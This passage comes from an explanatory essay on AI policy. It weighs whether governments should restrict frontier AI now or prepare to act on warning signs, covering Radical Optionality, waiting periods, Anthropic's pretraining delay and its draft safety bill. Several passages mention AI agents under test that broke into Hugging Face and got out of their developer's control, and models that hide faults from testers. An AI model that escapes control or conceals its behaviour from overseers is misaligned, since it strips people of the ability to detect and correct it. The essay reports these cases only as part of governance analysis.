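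They list 15 objectives for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. State laws have since filled some of the American gaps.

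A duty to document informs officials and also stops companies from leaving the dangers of their products unrecorded. Lawyers advise companies not to write these dangers down, because a plaintiff can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so that a careless company would stand out.

The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear than the food example implies. If a developer must complete a two-month independent assessment before each new training run, the requirement limits what it can do for those two months. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already voluntarily promised many of these steps. They concede that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but do not think that justifies keeping it from a democracy.

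Such rules shorten the time between someone noticing a warning sign and regulators hearing of it. In the Hugging Face case that gap was about seven weeks, from late May to mid-July. If capabilities double every four months, seven weeks is less than half a doubling, so the gain is useful but small compared with the months governments then took to respond. Reporting duties also don't help when a model successfully hides its behaviour, because its developer then has nothing to report.

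### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that building institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists to start.

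Many of their measures concern information. They want developers to report sensitive details to a federal office and publish the rest, with auditors checking both. They would also extend whistleblower protection, which under SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They want Congress to give the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, a legal basis and more money. New hiring rules would let the government compete for experts, and a reserve corps drawn from private companies could advise it in an emergency. Official security standards, enforced partly through federal contracts, would make it harder for foreign states to steal model weights.

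Winter and Bullock also want definitions that regulators can change. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after it was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost under $6 million. The comparison is rough, since a final run is only part of a model's cost, but it shows how quickly a threshold written into a statute can become outdated. For the same reason, they opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably not have repealed the moratorium or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

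The word "radical" refers to spending. They write that governments should spend almost without limit on these preparations, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost "a thousand times over". Whether it would depends on how much a measure reduces the risk and how large the loss would be. Suppose a measure has a 5 percent chance of reducing the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The expected benefit is $5 billion, which would easily justify a testing centre but not unlimited spending.

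#### Are the costs to innovation negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. The evidence for this is good in the case of reporting. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. Whistleblower protection and public hiring also place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome, and the burden depends on how long a developer must wait for the auditor. Protecting model weights against a hostile state may be the most burdensome measure, because a company may have to delay its work until the protection is ready.

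Their claim also covers only the preparations, and the point of preparing is to be able to impose heavier measures. A critic may worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians must supervise the agencies, and that a badly informed government is more likely to overreact. They worry more about abuse by the executive, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They say that in early 2026 the US Department of War was misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

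#### Powers that nobody uses

Because of this omission, a government could have excellent information but no power to stop a model, and would then have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis or stretch an old one to fit. Winter and Bullock do suggest conditional rules like Skladany's, which would help if they were in place beforehand.

Governments may not need more power to act early. One view, quoted on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, is that the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". Governments have been uneven in using the powers they have. American officials took two Anthropic models offline within a day in June 2026, but the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation four months after its powers took effect.

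The value of preparation depends on how likely the government is to act in time. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a restriction that prevents the loss sacrifices benefits worth 20. Imposing the restriction now gives an average gain of 50 − 20 = 30. A government that prepares and waits sacrifices the 20 only if the danger is real, so its average gain is 0.05 × (1,000 − 20) = 49 if it always acts in time. If it acts in time with probability u, the average gain is 49u, which exceeds 30 only if u is above 61 percent. If a usable warning has an 80 percent chance of arriving, and the government has an 80 percent chance of acting on it, u is 64 percent and preparing and waiting is slightly better. If the government's chance of acting on the warning is 70 percent, u is 56 percent and restricting now is better.

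### Restricting first and relaxing on proof

Advocates of a halt do not want to rely on a warning at all. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down does not remove the danger if the driver cannot see the edge, so "You need to stop the car!" The premise of another argument, quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that superintelligent AI would outcompete humanity and kill everyone. Its conclusion is that "Restricting AI development is therefore necessary for human survival."

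The AI Futures Project's own position has more stages. In July 2026 its researchers proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from developers and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *First look*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

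Winter and Bullock reject both a ban and a licensing regime like the FDA's, which would authorise only AI systems that developers had already proved safe. They argue that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the long-run risk, because authoritarian states would continue development. Advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so both restricting and allowing it carry a risk of catastrophe. Where nobody can calculate the balance, they prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

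The argument about authoritarian states is the strongest of these. If the American lead over China is no more than 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates, a unilateral halt until 2040 would last more than ten times as long as the lead. Lifland accepts this, which is why the plan depends on an international agreement. The rule of thumb is much weaker. The historical record cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to judge it, and good average outcomes are little evidence about the worst case.

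Winter and Bullock added in April 2026 that a treaty banning frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. No such treaty exists, but opinion inside the industry has moved since then. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their position is closer to Winter and Bullock's than to Häggström's.

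This group has more difficulty establishing what would count as proof of safety. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and expects that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. For now, Lifland also opposes making progress depend on whether each model's safeguards are good enough, because risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. The alternative is a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials can count computing power, so a cap is easier to enforce than a safety standard, but it gives them no test for when to lift the restriction. A halt does not require warning time, but it does require either a method of proving safety or a willingness to keep the halt in place for decades.

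### Resilience and ordinary law

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would enforce existing laws and encourage industry to regulate itself through voluntary standards. This avoids the mistakes of rules written too early. The United States largely left the early internet alone, but in 1992 it passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made obsolete.

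Winter and Bullock reply that Thierer's position tacitly assumes AI will stay within familiar limits. They argue that few people would defend a free market in nuclear weapons, and that AI might become as important militarily. The comparison would work if AI's military power were established, but Thierer can answer that it is not. Like Dickinson's reliance on the courts, Thierer's approach assumes that the first serious accident will be modest.

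Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a version that does not rely on doubting AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence and urge governments to reform institutions.

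The argument is strong for misuse and economic disruption. A hospital that has patched its software is safer whichever model is used to attack it, so officials need not identify the dangerous model in advance. Resilience is also one of the few defences that still work after a developer has published a model's weights. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin makes a related proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

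Slow adoption gives less protection against loss of control. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not depend on any hospital or bank adopting them. If developers use AI mainly to build better AI, dangerous abilities can grow inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Resilience depends on warning time, which is long for some harms and very short for others, so its advocates need to say which harms they mean.

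### Slowing down without an incident

In September 2026, before any disaster had forced developers to slow down, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation and announced what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

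The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

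Lifland's modelling, by contrast, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed a training run while its other research continued, so the company could still make progress. The two assessments are compatible because six weeks can matter a great deal to one company's position in a race while barely changing when the race ends.

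This also helps settle whether better security slows innovation as little as Winter and Bullock suppose. Anthropic lost six weeks of its lead by improving its security. A rule binding every leading developer would leave their relative positions much the same and delay overall progress by a few days. The effect on innovation is small only if the rule covers all of them, but Winter and Bullock suggest voluntary standards.

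#### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The table shows how much such waits would delay three milestones if developers applied them for as long as AI speeds up its own development.

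| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates for the first two milestones come from Lifland, whose longer period runs from 60 to 90 days. The superintelligence estimates come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also warns that the ranges around the medians are wide.

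Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". At the table's ratio of about 2.1 days gained per day of waiting, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour, but after the November essay he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

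A waiting period may be more valuable for what people learn during it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and that testing would take two months on average to reveal it. If testing finds no fault, the probability falls to about 16 percent after 14 days, 8 percent after 60 days and 5 percent after 90 days. Anthropic's experiment therefore gives little reassurance about any one model, but it lets the company practise a procedure it may need later. None of this helps with a fault that the model conceals from its testers.

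These decisions can be made without a warning, but they rely on the company that makes them. Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei responded in November by asking for legislation. Under the proposals, governments or organisations they license would test frontier models, and independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic had already begun to admit such evaluators.

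### When the government has to convince a judge

Six weeks before the second essay, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

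The size of the harm in Anthropic's draft matches the definition in the FRONTIER Act, but the draft would not let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

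Other provisions would have made the petition harder to win. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. States could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the automation of AI research.

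In 2026, this power probably would not have let the government respond to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved models that got out of their developer's control, which is one of the listed causes, but it injured nobody, and the government would have had to show that a far larger harm was imminent. A petition against the two Anthropic models in June would have taken longer than the order did and might have failed.

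The word "imminent" also rules out early action, even when the response takes a year and so has to begin a year before the harm. The standard of proof can also be too high. In the earlier release example, stopping a system is better than releasing it if the probability of danger is above 9 percent, or above 1 percent if the loss is ten times larger. If the court required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, a department that put the probability at 30 percent would lose the case, although it would be right to want the model stopped.

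Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The government had used other powers against the company that year, and a court can protect a developer from an official who acts out of spite. The calculation for prepared governments can include this protection. Suppose that misuse of an emergency power does society 10 units of harm on average, and that requiring a court's prior approval cuts the figure to 2 but makes timely action less likely. When the possible loss is 1,000, prior approval is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of timely action by less than 16 percentage points (8/49). When the possible loss is 10,000, the limit is 1.6 points. Prior review is therefore reasonable for moderate risks, but for extreme ones the expected harm from delay is very large. Review soon after a temporary order would preserve much of the protection with less delay.

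*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that critics attacked the draft as soon as it appeared and that Anthropic promised changes. Amodei's November essay instead proposed that government should be able to block releases, and also training and use inside a company, if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and developers would remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, according to passages quoted with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Replacing "imminent" with "unacceptable" would allow much earlier action. But stating principles in an essay is easier than drafting a bill, and officials would still have to decide what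 probability of harm is "unacceptable".

### Warning time, reversibility and trust

Whether it is better to restrict now or wait with the power ready depends heavily on the size of the loss and the benefits given up. The table extends the earlier example, again with a 5 percent chance of danger. The last column shows how likely timely government action must be to make waiting the better choice.

| Benefits lost by restricting | Loss if dangerous | Waiting is better if timely action is more likely than |
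|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 96% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 81% |

Warning time affects the last column directly. Somebody who expects small failures to precede large ones by several years can reasonably put the chance that a prepared government will act in time at 90 percent, which makes waiting right in three of the four rows. Somebody who expects capable systems to hide, or responses to take longer than the warning time allows, might put that chance at 40 percent and would restrict at once in every row but the third. Better reporting and more expert staff raise the chance of acting in time, and resilience reduces the loss, so all three make it safer to wait. The best argument for starting with them is that they are worth having under any of these views.

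Whether a government should wait for more evidence can depend on how reversible the activity is. Once model weights are published, it has almost no chance of acting in time, so waiting gains almost nothing. A government could therefore wait on hosted models but require proof of safety before anyone publishes the weights of the most capable ones. Restrictions also do less harm if they are easy to lift. A 60-day waiting period loses little if it proves unnecessary, but a halt until 2040 would delay medicines that some patients need sooner.

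Who should have the power to intervene depends on who can be trusted. Lifland accepts that decisions to block models will be contested but would still leave them to the government, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. Winter and Bullock fear that an executive could abuse emergency powers, so they would build up expertise first. Someone who distrusts both companies and officials has reason to prefer fixed rules, such as a waiting period or a cap on computing power, because these leave less to anyone's judgment. Such rules apply even without a warning sign, but they don't adjust when one appears, so a legislature that relies on them still has to decide who may tighten them in an emergency.
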